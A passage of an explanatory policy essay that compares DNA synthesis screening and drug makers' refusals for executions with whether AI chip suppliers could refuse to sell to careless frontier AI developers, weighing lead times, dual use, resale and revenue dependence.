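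Governments have started to make the voluntary checks mandatory. In 2024, the Biden administration published a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July called for enforceable customer screening and a way for companies to share information about suspicious customers. The European Commission proposed legal duties for sellers in December 2025 as part of its European Biotech Act. In early 2026, American senators introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill that would have the Commerce Department require screening. Several members of the consortium have supported mandatory rules, which would impose the same costs on their competitors.

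The screening's effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks it discouraged. But it has at least given lawmakers a working standard and some idea of the cost. If a few chip companies each required the same outside safety test, they could give lawmakers the same help with a later law, even if some developers avoided the test in the meantime.

### How AI chips differ

Suppliers of leading AI chips should find it easier to make a refusal effective than suppliers of any of these products, because so few companies can make the chips. When about 25 drug manufacturers refused to supply drugs for executions, a local pharmacist could still mix a substitute. Even a rich company would need years to design a substitute for an Nvidia chip, and would then need capacity in TSMC's factories and memory from one of three companies.

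Long lead times also give chip sellers leverage. Unit 8200 could copy its files to another cloud in days, and the Defense Department took about seven months to replace Claude. A frontier developer that loses a large chip order may have to find a new supplier, wait for production, adapt its software and prepare a data centre for different machines. In a shortage, its new order would also wait behind those of other customers.

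Chip makers also find it harder to refuse customers, because chips have so many uses. A drug company can sell to hospitals and turn away prisons, since the kind of buyer usually shows what the drug is for. A developer may use the same chips to serve hospitals, test its models for dangerous abilities and train a model that nobody should build. To prevent one of these uses, the seller would have to block them all, or attach conditions and find out whether the developer kept them. OpenAI runs the models itself under its arrangement with the Defense Department, which is closer to what a cloud company can do than to what a chip maker can.

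Resale is a problem for both drugs and chips, but chips last longer. Arkansas had to hurry its executions because its midazolam was about to expire, and Indiana has to replace its pentobarbital every 90 days, so a state that loses its supplier soon runs out. A leading chip can stay in use at the frontier for about four years and be resold several times. A refused developer can therefore keep working with the chips it has while it looks for someone willing to sell or rent it more.

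Money may be the largest obstacle to similar refusals by AI hardware companies. Pfizer lost almost nothing by refusing to supply drugs for a few dozen executions a year, a use that embarrassed drug makers, and the Defense Department's contract was worth a tiny fraction of Anthropic's sales. But Anthropic provides about a third of SpaceX's revenue, and a chip company that refused a careless frontier developer would often lose one of its best customers.
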